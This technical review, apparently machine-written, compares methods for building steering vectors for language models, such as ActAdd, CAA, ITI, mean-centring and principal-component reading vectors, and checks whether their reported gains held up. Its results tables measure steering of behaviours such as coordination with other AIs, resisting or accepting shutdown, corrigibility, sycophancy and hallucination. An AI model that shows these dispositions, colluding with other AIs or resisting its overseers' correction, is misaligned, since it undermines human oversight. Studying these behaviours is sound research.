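# Methods for constructing steering vectors, 2023–2025: what each variant added and whether the gains held up

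## What a steering vector is and which choices go into making one

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal activations while the model generates text, to make some behaviour more or less likely. The behaviour may be a topic, a tone, a habit such as flattery, or the refusal of harmful requests. The usual alternatives are fine-tuning, which trains the model's weights (the numbers set in training) further, and prompting, which asks for the behaviour in words. Steering changes neither the weights nor the prompt. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, treat it as a distinct form of adaptation whose effects are local and easy to reverse.

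### How activations pass through a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The models in this literature are nearly all transformers, which pass these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a feedforward step processes each token's list separately. Each step adds its output to the list it received, and the running total is called the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one layer. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-2-XL for some of the early experiments. In this 1.5-billion-parameter model, each activation holds 1,600 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for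 every possible next token.

Since every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it, whatever a researcher adds at layer 10 enters the input of layer 11 and affects all the layers above. Write h for the activation at the chosen layer and token, v for the steering vector and c for the coefficient, the number that sets its strength. Steering then replaces h as follows:

h → h + c·v

A positive c pushes towards the behaviour, a negative c pushes away from it, and c = 0 gives back the original model. Turner and colleagues call such vectors "virtual bias terms" (a bias is a constant that a layer adds regardless of its input). Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* that adding a steering vector in a feedforward layer is equivalent to editing that layer's bias. In GPT-2-XL, this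 edit changes 1,600 numbers in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and it is not obvious why so small an edit should change behaviour predictably.

### The idea that concepts are directions

The expectation that steering would work came from earlier research on learned representations. In word2vec, a 2013 system that assigns each word a vector, subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a point close to "queen". Researchers working on image generators found that they could make a face smile by shifting the picture's internal code along one direction. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) generalise the word-vector result into the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network encodes high-level concepts as directions in its activation space. If that is right, moving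 an activation along the direction for honesty should increase honesty and leave other things roughly unchanged.

The linear representation hypothesis has several versions, and one can hold without another. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes three, following a formal account by Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch. In the subspace version, pairs of inputs that differ in one concept all differ along a shared direction. In the measurement version, the concept can be detected by a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. In the intervention version, adding a steering vector changes the concept in the output. Steering needs the intervention version, which a good probe does not guarantee, because a direction may track a concept without influencing what the model writes. Park and colleagues showed that the three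 versions agree under a suitable inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, but most steering recipes use the ordinary one.

Researchers usually compare steering vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they are opposite. In 1,600 dimensions, two random directions typically score within a few hundredths of zero, so even 0.3 is far from chance. But stretching the space along one axis changes the angles, even though a linear probe could still recover all the same information. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues more generally that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

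Several findings support the hypothesis. Linear probes recover many concepts, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes work in which one simple probe separated true from false statements across varied topics. Interventions on models trained to play board games have also changed which moves the models treat as legal. But Wehner and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction captures. Bartoszcze and colleagues conclude that a weak form of the hypothesis (some features are linear) has much better support than a strong form (all of them are). Steering requires only the weak form, but under that form a given behaviour may not have a usable direction.

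The argument is also somewhat circular. Wehner and colleagues count the success of steering as evidence for the hypothesis, but according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a substantial fraction of papers assume the hypothesis to justify tools such as steering vectors. A vector that works is also weaker evidence than it looks. Wehner and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers found 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that each made a model write code, so finding one of them hardly shows that it is *the* representation of coding.

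Networks also seem to store more features than they have dimensions, an idea known as superposition. These features cannot all be perpendicular, so a push along one also moves others. This is one likely source of steering's side effects, such as lost fluency, accuracy or relevance.

### The choices a recipe must make

Making and using a steering vector v requires choosing the example data, the token position at which to read activations, the layer, the rule that turns activations into v, the coefficient, and where to insert v.

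The data usually come as contrast pairs, two inputs that differ mainly in whether they show the target behaviour. A researcher might give the model the same question twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie, or attach two different answers to one question. Any other difference within the pairs also ends up in the vector. If the honest answer is always option A, v will partly encode the letter A, so Wehner and colleagues advise randomising the order of the answers. Most papers in their survey use 100 to 1,000 examples, though Turner and colleagues needed only two prompts.

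The next choice is the token position. The model produces an activation for every token, and a steering vector can be built from the last one, the average of all of them, or the one at a token with special meaning, such as the answer letter. Wehner and colleagues (2025) judged the evidence on the best position "unclear". Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) later tested this directly in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, using three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They changed only the source text and the position, and kept the steering formula, the construction rules and the search over layers and strengths fixed.

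The best token position for reading activations depends on the text. When the text was only a prompt requesting the behaviour, reading at the last token gave an average success rate of 48%, compared with 33% for averaging over the tokens. When the text contained both prompt and answer, averaging gave 43% and the last token 25%. Averaging over just the tokens of an answer that displays the behaviour gave 20%. Each figure is the best result from a search over many settings, so anyone using one fixed setting should expect a lower rate. The spread between these figures is still as large as many of the gains that papers credit to a new formula.

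The choice of layer matters because the same examples yield a different vector at each layer. Researchers commonly compute a vector for every layer and test which works. Turner and colleagues had the most success with middle layers.

Then there is the rule for getting from activations to v, the part that usually gives a method its name. The simplest is the mean difference:

v = (average activation on positive examples) − (average activation on negative examples)

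Another method takes the principal component of the differences within contrast pairs, which is the direction along which those differences vary most. The calculation doesn't determine the vector's sign, so a further step must decide which direction means "more". A third method uses the weights of a linear probe as the vector. Researchers can also take a direction that seems to match the concept from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Gradient descent can also optimise a vector, adjusting v step by step until the model's outputs score well on some objective, while the model's weights stay frozen. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) put most of these methods behind one interface in their toolkit EasySteer, which suggests how interchangeable they are in practice.

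The coefficient c is hard to choose and to compare across papers. Only the product c·v enters the formula, so doubling v and halving c changes nothing. The length of a mean difference depends on the data, while a principal component normally has length 1. Coefficients from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers rescale their vectors in the same way. Too small a coefficient has no visible effect, and too large a coefficient produces broken text. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which one fixed coefficient was too weak for some inputs and too strong for others. Researchers use "steerability" to mean how far a behaviour changes as the coefficient rises, measured for one input or for a whole behaviour.

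The final choice is where to add v. The layer and positions can differ from those used to compute it. Methods vary in whether they add v to part of the prompt or to every token the model generates, at one layer or many, and to the residual stream or to single attention heads. In conditional steering, whether v is added, or how much of it, also depends on the current input or token.

Because there are six choices, two papers can use the same rule and still build quite different vectors. They can also measure success differently. Many now use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs. Ye and colleagues had their judge check each output for the target behaviour and for readability, and counted only outputs that passed both checks. If the judge ignored readability, larger coefficients would score better. Papers also differ in whether they include a prompting baseline,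 in which researchers ask the model in words for the same behaviour.

### How fast the variants came

The table lists some of the better-known variants and when each was first released. Several replace the fixed vector with a more general operation, but researchers usually present the two as competing methods.

| Date | Variant | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Latent steering vectors | Gradient descent finds a vector that makes a frozen model produce a chosen sentence |
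| June 2023 | Inference-time intervention (ITI) | Linear probes select the attention heads to steer |
| August 2023 | Activation addition (ActAdd) | The difference between two prompts, with no optimisation |
| October 2023 | Reading vector from linear artificial tomography (LAT) | Principal component of many differences |
| December 2023 | Mean-centring | Subtracts an average over general text, so no opposite examples are necessary |
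| December 2023 | Contrastive activation addition (CAA) | Mean difference over many contrast pairs |
| March 2024 | Steering several behaviours at once | A different layer for each behaviour's vector |
| April 2024 | Low-rank representation fine-tuning (LoReFT) | A learned edit within a small subspace |
| Mid-2024 | Bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO) | Pairs of preferred and rejected answers train the vector |
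| Mid-2024 | Dynamic activation composition | Strength varies during generation |
| September 2024 | Conditional activation steering (CAST) | A check on the input decides whether to steer |
| September 2024 | Householder pseudo-rotation | Turns the activation and keeps its length |
| October 2024 | Conceptors | A matrix rescales activations along several directions |
| November 2024 | SAE-targeted steering | Builds a vector to activate chosen autoencoder features |
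| January 2025 | ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to detect a concept and steer it |
| February 2025 | Multi-attribute targeted intervention | Several vectors, each acting on selected tokens only |
| July 2025 | Persona vectors | Automatic contrast prompts from a description of a character trait |

*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) include still others in their accounts of this lineage. Wehner and colleagues drew on more than 130 papers for their February 2025 survey and put the number released in the preceding year at over 100. Their definition also covers methods that edit weights, so these figures are not limited to steering vectors. Ostermann and colleagues searched the abstracts of the main computational-linguistics conferences for the word "steer" and found 22 papers in 2023, 57 in 2024 and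 128 in 2025. At NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, the counts were 6, 14 and 60. A keyword search also catches papers that use the word loosely, so the growth is more informative than the totals.

Researchers put much more work into developing steering methods than into testing them. Of 87 papers published by the end of August 2024 that Wehner and colleagues classified, 60 aimed to improve the methods, 22 mainly applied them and only 3 aimed to evaluate them. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a later steering benchmark, similarly describes a literature focused on constructing steering signals, with the question of how to evaluate their reliability still open. Wehner and colleagues found several papers reporting that their own new optimisation method beat vectors read from activations, but the researchers proposing the simpler vectors had apparently not run that comparison. In the two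 comparisons that Wehner and colleagues consider unbiased, reading from activations worked better for steering the sentiment of a text, while optimisation worked better for concrete topics.

A higher score in the paper that introduces a variant can therefore have several explanations. The variant may give better control, in which case it should beat the older method on the same model, with the same data and equal tuning effort, without worse side effects. It may produce nearly the same vector as an older method, which cosine similarity can suggest and matching effects on behaviour can confirm. Or the higher score may come from how the variant was tested, through a favourable set of behaviours, a lenient judge, or a baseline whose layer and coefficient nobody tuned. The mean difference is the natural place to begin, since most later variants tried to improve on it.

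## Averaging differences: from one prompt pair to contrastive activation addition

Activation Addition (ActAdd) is the smallest case of the mean-difference method. It subtracts the activations for one negative prompt from those for one positive prompt. Turner and colleagues used the prompts "Love" and "Hate" to make GPT-2-XL's text more loving.

1. Pad the shorter prompt with spaces until both prompts have the same number of tokens.
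2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations that enter a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the negative prompt's activations from the positive prompt's, token by token, and multiply the result by a coefficient, usually below 15.
4. Run the model on the user's prompt, add the result to the activations of its first few tokens at the same layer, and let the model continue.

Step 3 gives one difference per token, so an ActAdd "vector" is a short sequence of vectors. They affect the generated tokens only indirectly, through attention. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered one wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

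Turner and colleagues measured the effect more systematically with a vector for weddings. They used perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Steering cut perplexity to 0.875 of its original value on sentences about weddings and left it almost unchanged, at 0.994, on other sentences. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence instead gave 0.890 and 1.132, so this simple prompt helped nearly as much on wedding sentences but made predictions worse on the others. With the vector added at the best layer, over 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, up from about 2% without steering.

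The added vectors are large. At a coefficient of 10, which worked for an "Anger" minus "Calm" vector, the added vector was nearly ten times as long as the activation it was added to. Random vectors of the same length changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did, but had little visible effect on what the text was about. This is decent evidence that the vector's direction matters, not only its length.

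But many vectors failed. Adding "Love" without subtracting another prompt did not remove the insults. A vector meant to make the model shout a phrase after each mention of a goose produced gibberish. The anger vector stopped working on Llama-13B, as did one meant to discourage talk of people getting hurt and one that had made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

A 2024 revision of the paper added standard benchmarks. The love–hate vector lowered the average toxicity score of OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, from 0.134 to 0.112, and that of Llama-3-8B from 0.114 to 0.108. The toxicity scores for the prompting baseline and most rival methods came from earlier papers that sampled text under different settings, so the comparison with the unsteered model is more informative. The paper also claims the best success rate for turning negative film reviews positive, 0.669, but that figure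 comes from Llama-3. On OPT, ActAdd reached 0.564, compared with 0.624 for a rival decoding method that produced much less fluent text.

### From one pair to hundreds

In an early blog post, *Experiments in Evaluating Steering Vectors*, an independent researcher had ChatGPT write several prompt pairs about weddings and used GPT-3 to grade the steered text. The pairs varied a lot in strength, and a pair that worked on one prompt could fail on another. The average of the three best vectors scored higher than any of them alone, but a commenter noted that its completions focused excessively on weddings and had little to do with the prompt.

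There is a simple reason why averaging should help. Suppose that each pair's difference is the sum of a part s, which all pairs share, and a part n that is peculiar to the pair's wording:

difference = s + n

If the parts specific to each pair are independent, averaging over N pairs leaves s intact and shrinks those parts by a factor of about √N, which is 17 for 290 pairs and 32 for 1,000. Averaging can't remove anything irrelevant that all the pairs share, because that is part of s.

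Contrastive activation addition (CAA) applies this idea with a very uniform kind of pair. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, which some later papers cite under Nina Panickssery's earlier surname, Rimsky, used multiple-choice questions with two answers. One question tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang, and asks whether it consents. Answer A is yes and answer B is no. The researchers ran the model on the question followed by the letter for the target behaviour, then on the same question followed by the other letter. They recorded the activation at the letter itself and averaged the differences:

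v = (1/N) · Σ [a(question, matching letter) − a(question, opposite letter)]

Here a is the activation at the chosen layer and N is the number of questions, which ranged from 290 to 1,000 depending on the behaviour. The two inputs in each pair differ in a single token, so subtracting their activations removes most of what is specific to the question. It makes sense to look for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in an answer letter such as A because the letter determines which answer the model has given. When Panickssery and colleagues made Llama 2 Chat continue from a given letter, it typically went on to justify that option.

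ActAdd modifies the start of the prompt, whereas CAA adds one vector, at one layer, to every token after the prompt. The researchers rescaled the CAA vectors so that a coefficient of 1 added a vector of the same length for every behaviour.

Panickssery and colleagues did not run ActAdd on the same models, so we can't tell from their results how much of CAA's success comes from averaging, from the question format or from adding the vector at more positions. The answer letter also may not be the best token to take activations from. In one comparison in *Genesis Steering* (2026), a CAA vector from the letter had a success rate of at most 4%, while one averaged over the tokens of the answer reached 18%.

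### The original results for CAA

Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, with 50 held-out questions for each behaviour. On multiple choice, the score is the average probability that the model gives to the answer matching the behaviour. For open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 0 to 10. All figures below are for layer 13, which they chose partly based on a sweep over layers on the same test questions.

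| Behaviour | 13B, multiple choice: −1 | 0 | +1 | 7B, open-ended: −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Short-sightedness about rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| "Survival instinct" | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
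| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

The column headings −1, 0 and +1 are coefficients. The label "Survival instinct" is misleading because a higher score means the model accepts being shut down.

In one of the strongest results, the multiple-choice score for corrigibility rose from 0.57 to 0.83 with the vector added and fell to 0.45 with it subtracted, and the open-ended replies moved the same way. But multiple choice is the easiest test for these vectors, which were built from the same kind of question. Even on that test, steering failed for sycophancy, since adding and subtracting the vector both lowered the score. On open-ended questions, the sycophancy score moved in the right direction, from 0.58 to 1.26, though both scores are near the bottom of the scale.

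Refusal shows the opposite problem. The 7B model's multiple-choice score for refusal rose from 0.74 to 0.89, but its open-ended score stayed at about 4.6 whether the researchers added the vector, subtracted it or left it out. At least at this coefficient, that appears to conflict with the paper's statement that steering raised and lowered GPT-4's ratings for all seven behaviours. The smaller differences are hard to interpret because there were 50 questions per behaviour and these tables have no error bars.

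CAA looks less impressive when compared with a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the conversation). On the 13B model, a prompt of one or two sentences raised corrigibility to 0.79, close to CAA's 0.83. CAA alone beat the prompt alone on four of the seven behaviours and lost on three. One of the four was hallucination, where the prompt did not move the score in the intended direction. The better argument for CAA is that adding the vector on top of the prompt raised the score further for five of the seven behaviours, including corrigibility, which reached 0.93.

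Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts might have had a larger effect, since they tried several but could not test every possible one. They argue that CAA is more reliable because it needs no search over prompts. This argument is weak, because CAA needs hundreds of questions and a search over layers and coefficients.

The fine-tuning baseline wasn't tuned either. It made one pass over the same questions with an untested learning rate, yet it still beat CAA alone on five of the seven behaviours in open-ended text. One of the exceptions was sycophancy, which the fine-tuned model had plainly not learned, since it chose the sycophantic answer only 44% of the time on held-out questions. CAA needed less compute, taking about five minutes on one GPU compared with ten minutes on two.

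To check for side effects, the researchers used 570 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and measured the probability that the 13B model gave to the correct answer. It was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it, which they describe as no significant effect. However, they had reduced each question to two options, so guessing would score 0.50. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the probability to 0.57, which removed nearly half of the model's margin over guessing.

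Later work supports the basic effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), for instance, found that on held-out data, CAA vectors clearly outperformed both random vectors of equal length and vectors computed from shuffled labels. The method also remains a common default, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) adopts it as "simpler and well-supported".

### Inference-time intervention: steering selected attention heads

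Six months before CAA, *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) had already used a mean difference to make models more truthful. The method, ITI, acts on attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, and each produces its own short activation.

The data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, with several true and false answers to each. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on every head to tell true answers from false ones. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best classified 83.3% of held-out examples correctly. They kept the 48 best heads and, for every token the model generated, shifted each of these heads' activations x:

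x → x + α·σ·θ

Here θ is the direction from the average false answer to the average true one, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α is a strength the user sets. Li and colleagues chose α = 15 for most tests. Unlike CAA, ITI selects which heads to steer and adapts the scale to each head.

Both the direction and the selection of heads affected the score, which multiplied truthfulness by informativeness. With the strength tuned separately for each option, the unsteered LLaMA-7B scored 30.5%, a random direction 31.2%, the probe's own weights 34.8% and the mean difference 42.3%. Steering every head gave only 35.4%. The result for the mean difference has held up elsewhere. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark also found that it steered better, and there is a proof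 that it is optimal in a worst-case sense.

ITI's main result was on Alpaca, a LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions, whose score doubled from 32.5% to 65.1%. The score includes informativeness because a model can be truthful by answering "I have no comment" to everything, and ITI produced more such answers as the intervention strength rose. Prompting did better than ITI in the one direct comparison, which limited each method to 5% of the questions. LLaMA-7B scored 43.5% with ITI, 49.5% with example questions and answers in the prompt, and 51.4% with both.

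Several groups have since rerun ITI, usually as a baseline for their own methods. In *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention*, Jiang, So and colleagues (2025) tested three of the original models on the same benchmark, with the original settings but a different LLM judge.

| Model | Original: unsteered → ITI | Rerun: unsteered → ITI |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% → 42.3% | 21.2% → 26.5% |
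| Alpaca | 32.5% → 65.1% | 30.4% → 37.7% |
| Vicuna | 51.5% → 74.0% | 38.2% → 49.3% |

ITI helped every time, but the gain on Alpaca fell from 33 points to 7 in the rerun. The judge may explain some of the drop. The rerun also seems to have steered the model less strongly. Jiang and colleagues report a shift of 0.14 in Alpaca's next-token probabilities, compared with 0.61 for Li and colleagues on the same measure. So the rerun doesn't refute the original figure, but it is a reason not to expect ITI to double the score.

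Results on other models are modest too. *LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) found that ITI raised multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA from 28.4% to 33.4% for Llama 2 7B but lowered it from 31.5% to 29.7% for Gemma-7B. In *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026), ITI raised the truthfulness of Llama 2 7B Chat only from 56.4% to 57.6%. The result was more favourable in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024), which compared the probabilities a model gives to truthful and hallucinated text and found that ITI widened the gap.

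Yin and colleagues also tested the choice of heads separately from the choice of vector. They optimised new vectors by gradient descent, both at the heads that ITI's probes select and at random heads. Averaged over three models and three tasks, accuracy was 71.9% with ITI's heads and 69.4% with random ones. Selecting heads with probes therefore helps somewhat, but much less than the original comparison with steering every head might suggest.

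One likely reason for the uneven results is that a head can detect truthfulness without promoting it. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied five concepts in three newer models and found heads that separate positive from negative examples very well, but where adding the mean difference suppresses the concept. ITI picks heads by how well they detect a concept, so it picks some of these. Reversing the sign for such heads improved ITI in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%.

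### Mean-centring: steering without an opposite

ActAdd, CAA and ITI all need negative examples, and some targets have no natural opposite. It is not obvious what to subtract from fantasy stories, for example. The simplest alternative is to average the activations over many fantasy stories and use the average itself as the steering vector, but this works badly. Activations do not spread evenly around zero. They share a large offset in one direction, whatever the text is about. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, describe each activation x as a sum:

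x = α·f + b + noise

In this formula f is the direction for the target property, α is how strongly the text shows it, and b is the common offset. Averaging over the target texts removes the noise but leaves α·f + b, and b can be much the larger part. Mean-centring estimates b by averaging activations over general text similar to the model's training data, and subtracts it:

v = (average over target texts) − (average over general text)

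This is still a mean difference, with general text as the negative set. It also suggests why ActAdd's "Love" vector had so little effect when "Hate" was not subtracted from it. That vector was probably mostly the offset.

Jorgensen and colleagues showed the problem by listing the words closest to each vector in GPT-2-XL. Without centring, the lists for fantasy, science fiction and sport all had the same five words, including "unthinkable" and "enormous". With centring, the list for fantasy included "enchanted" and "magical", and the list for sport included "victorious". In a second test, where GPT-2 Small continued toxic comments, a centred vector from a set of loving texts reduced toxicity more than either the uncentred version or ActAdd's love–hate pair.

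The paper's clearest figures on centring come from function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as naming a country's capital. At the best layer of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, centring raised average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from two tasks, naming capitals and translating from English to French. The baseline was the plain average, not the more elaborate procedure originally recommended for function vectors. Centring did not help at every layer, and the size of the offset did not predict where it would help.

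Nobody seems to have rerun these comparisons independently, though ITI and CAA have been rerun many times. The argument for subtracting an offset is sound but applies only when there is no contrast set. As *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) points out, a constant offset cancels in a difference of two means, so centring the activations first would not change a CAA vector.

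## Principal-component reading vectors and the dispute with the mean difference

The main alternative to averaging differences is to take their principal component, the direction along which they vary most. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) presented this approach in *Representation Engineering* as linear artificial tomography (LAT). They distinguish reading, or detecting a concept in a model's activations, from control, or changing the activations to alter behaviour. They designed LAT for reading and call its output a reading vector, but they also tried steering models by adding reading vectors to their activations.

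### How LAT works

LAT has three steps:

1. Put each example text into a task template that makes the model consider the concept. The template for truthfulness shows a question and an answer, and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is".
2. Run the model and record the activation at the last token, just before the model would give its verdict.
3. Arrange the activations in pairs, subtract one member of each pair from the other, and compute the first principal component of the differences.

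A new text's score is the dot product of its activation and the reading vector, and a higher score means more of the concept. Zou and colleagues usually needed only 5 to 128 pairs to compute the vector. When they used LAT to judge which of two scenarios was more pleasant, leaving out the template greatly reduced accuracy.

They use a second version for things a model does, such as lying, which they call functions. The model processes the same text under two opposite instructions, for example to pretend to be an honest person and to pretend to be a dishonest one, and LAT collects activations at every token of the response. Before computing the principal component, they reverse the sign of every other difference:

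v = first principal component of the vectors (−1)^i · (a_i⁺ − a_i⁻)

Here a_i⁺ and a_i⁻ are the activations under the two instructions for pair i. Much of the later dispute depends on the factor (−1)^i.

Zou and colleagues describe LAT as unsupervised because the pairs can be random unlabelled texts. Some labels are still necessary because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. In one truthfulness test, they used 25 labelled examples to choose the sign and the best layer.

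### Reading truthfulness and steering towards it

The best-known LAT result comes from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The standard test selects the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, while LAT selects the answer whose activation scores highest on the reading vector. This raised accuracy for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat from 29.9% to between 65.9% and 69.8%, depending on the example texts. LAT only read the model's activations, so it did not change the model's output.

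Steering with a reading vector had a much smaller effect:

| Llama 2 Chat | Standard accuracy | Reading with LAT | Steering: ActAdd variant | Steering: reading vector | Steering: contrast vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0% | 55.0–58.9% | 33.7% | 34.1% | 47.9% |
| 13B | 35.9% | 49.6–54.2% | 38.8% | 42.4% | 54.0% |

On the 7B model, adding the reading vector gained 3 points, about the same as a simple difference between prompts. The 18.1-point improvement that Zou and colleagues highlight in their introduction comes from the contrast vector on the 13B model. A contrast vector is computed separately for each input. The model processes the input under two opposite instructions, and the difference between the resulting activations steers that input only. This takes more than three times the usual computation and involves no principal component.

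When Zou and colleagues asked the models to rate each answer's truthfulness in words, the 13B model reached 50.3% and the 70B model 59.2%, so much of LAT's gain over the standard test in these larger models came from asking a different question. The 7B model reached only 32.2% this way, so in its case LAT did extract information that was missing from the model's ratings.

Later work confirms that LAT is a useful detector but not an especially strong one. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, tested it with Llama 3.1 8B on HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting hallucinated answers. LAT classified 77.3% of examples correctly, compared with 92.8% for a logistic-regression probe on the best single layer. When they applied the same directions to a broader set of hallucinations, LAT scored 80.1% and the probe 71.0%. LAT was only slightly better there than asking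 the model directly, which scored 76.8%.

Zou and colleagues' paper popularised principal components, but here too the mean difference did best overall, in experiments on "utility", or how pleasant a situation is. They built vectors for utility in the 13B model, then used each one to classify scenarios, added and subtracted it while the model completed 250 unfinished scenarios, and removed its direction from the activations to see whether classification got worse. The principal component also did well in all three tests.

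### Im and Li's theorem

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, argue that the mean difference is the optimal steering vector. Let h₋ be the activation for the negative member of a contrast pair and h₊ the activation for the positive one. Im and Li look for the fixed vector v that moves h₋ as close as possible to h₊, measured by the average squared distance:

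L(v) = E‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖²

E means the average over all pairs. The proof is short. The gradient of L with respect to v is 2v − 2E[h₊ − h₋], which is zero only when

v = E[h₊ − h₋] = m

This is the mean difference. L is convex (bowl-shaped), so it is at its minimum where its gradient is zero. The theorem is a case of the familiar fact that the mean of a set of points minimises the average squared distance to them.

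Writing d for h₊ − h₋ makes the cost of choosing another vector visible:

L(v) = E‖d − m‖² + ‖m − v‖²

The first term measures how much the pairs differ from one another, and no fixed vector can reduce it. The second is the extra error from using v instead of m.

The theorem is correct, but it concerns the distance between activations, not the model's behaviour. Squared distance counts every direction equally, while later layers may respond strongly to some directions and barely to others. A vector that leaves the activations further from the positive examples could therefore change the output more than the mean difference does. The theorem also holds when the contrast pairs are poor, so a mean difference that partly encodes an answer letter still counts as optimal.

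The theorem also does not imply that m has a large advantage over vectors that point in nearly the same direction. Researchers normally tune the coefficient, so only the direction of v matters. With the best coefficient, a vector whose cosine similarity to m is r reduces the squared distance by r² times as much as m does, or about 90% as much when r = 0.95. The advantage of m over a principal component therefore depends on the angle between them, which the theorem does not determine.

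### The comparison on Llama 2 Chat

Im and Li also compared the vectors experimentally, using Llama 2 7B Chat and CAA's multiple-choice format. They took all activations from the residual stream at layer 13 and steered at that layer. For each vector, they chose a coefficient between 0.5 and 3 on separate validation questions. The table gives the average probability, in percent, of the answer that matches the behaviour.

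| Behaviour | Mean difference | Principal component of differences | Principal component of activations | Classifier weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 85.7 | 64.3 | 63.9 | 79.5 |
| Refusal | 87.5 | 64.5 | 64.9 | 79.2 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 68.9 | 46.7 | 46.9 | 41.7 |
| One-boxing (a choice in a decision-theory puzzle) | 65.1 | 50.8 | 50.5 | 54.0 |
| Awareness of being an AI | 64.9 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 40.3 |
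| "Survival instinct" | 61.7 | 54.5 | 54.8 | 43.1 |
| Wealth-seeking | 63.8 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 55.8 |

The mean difference performed best on all seven behaviours, often by more than 10 points. It also had the strongest effect on all seven when Im and Li subtracted the vectors.

The principal components seem to have had very little effect. Adding the principal component of the differences gave a refusal score of 64.5 and subtracting it gave 63.0, compared with 87.5 and 23.3 for the mean difference. One possible reason is that Im and Li scaled each principal component to length 1 but left the mean difference at its natural length. They then tried the same six coefficients for both, so no principal-component vector could be longer than 3. Panickssery and colleagues had already warned that fixed coefficients can distort comparisons when vectors differ in length, although they were concerned with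 comparisons between layers.

Im and Li's plots for corrigibility suggest that the direction was also wrong, so length is probably not the whole explanation. Positive and negative activations formed separate groups along the mean difference but not along the principal component of the differences. The direction that separated them was almost perpendicular to that component. This is surprising because the method had detected truthfulness and honesty quite well.

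### Why reversing signs matters

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that activations have only two dimensions and that four contrast pairs give these differences:

(3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 1), (3, −1)

The mean difference is (3, 0). Standard principal component analysis first subtracts the mean from every vector, which removes the part that all the pairs share and leaves (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1). These vary only along the second axis, so the principal component is (0, 1), at right angles to the mean difference.

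Now reverse the sign of every other difference before starting:

(3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, 1), (−3, 1)

The mean is now (0, 1). Subtracting it leaves (3, 0), (−3, 0), (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and the principal component is (1, 0), which points along the original mean difference. The two versions of the method give perpendicular vectors from the same contrast pairs.

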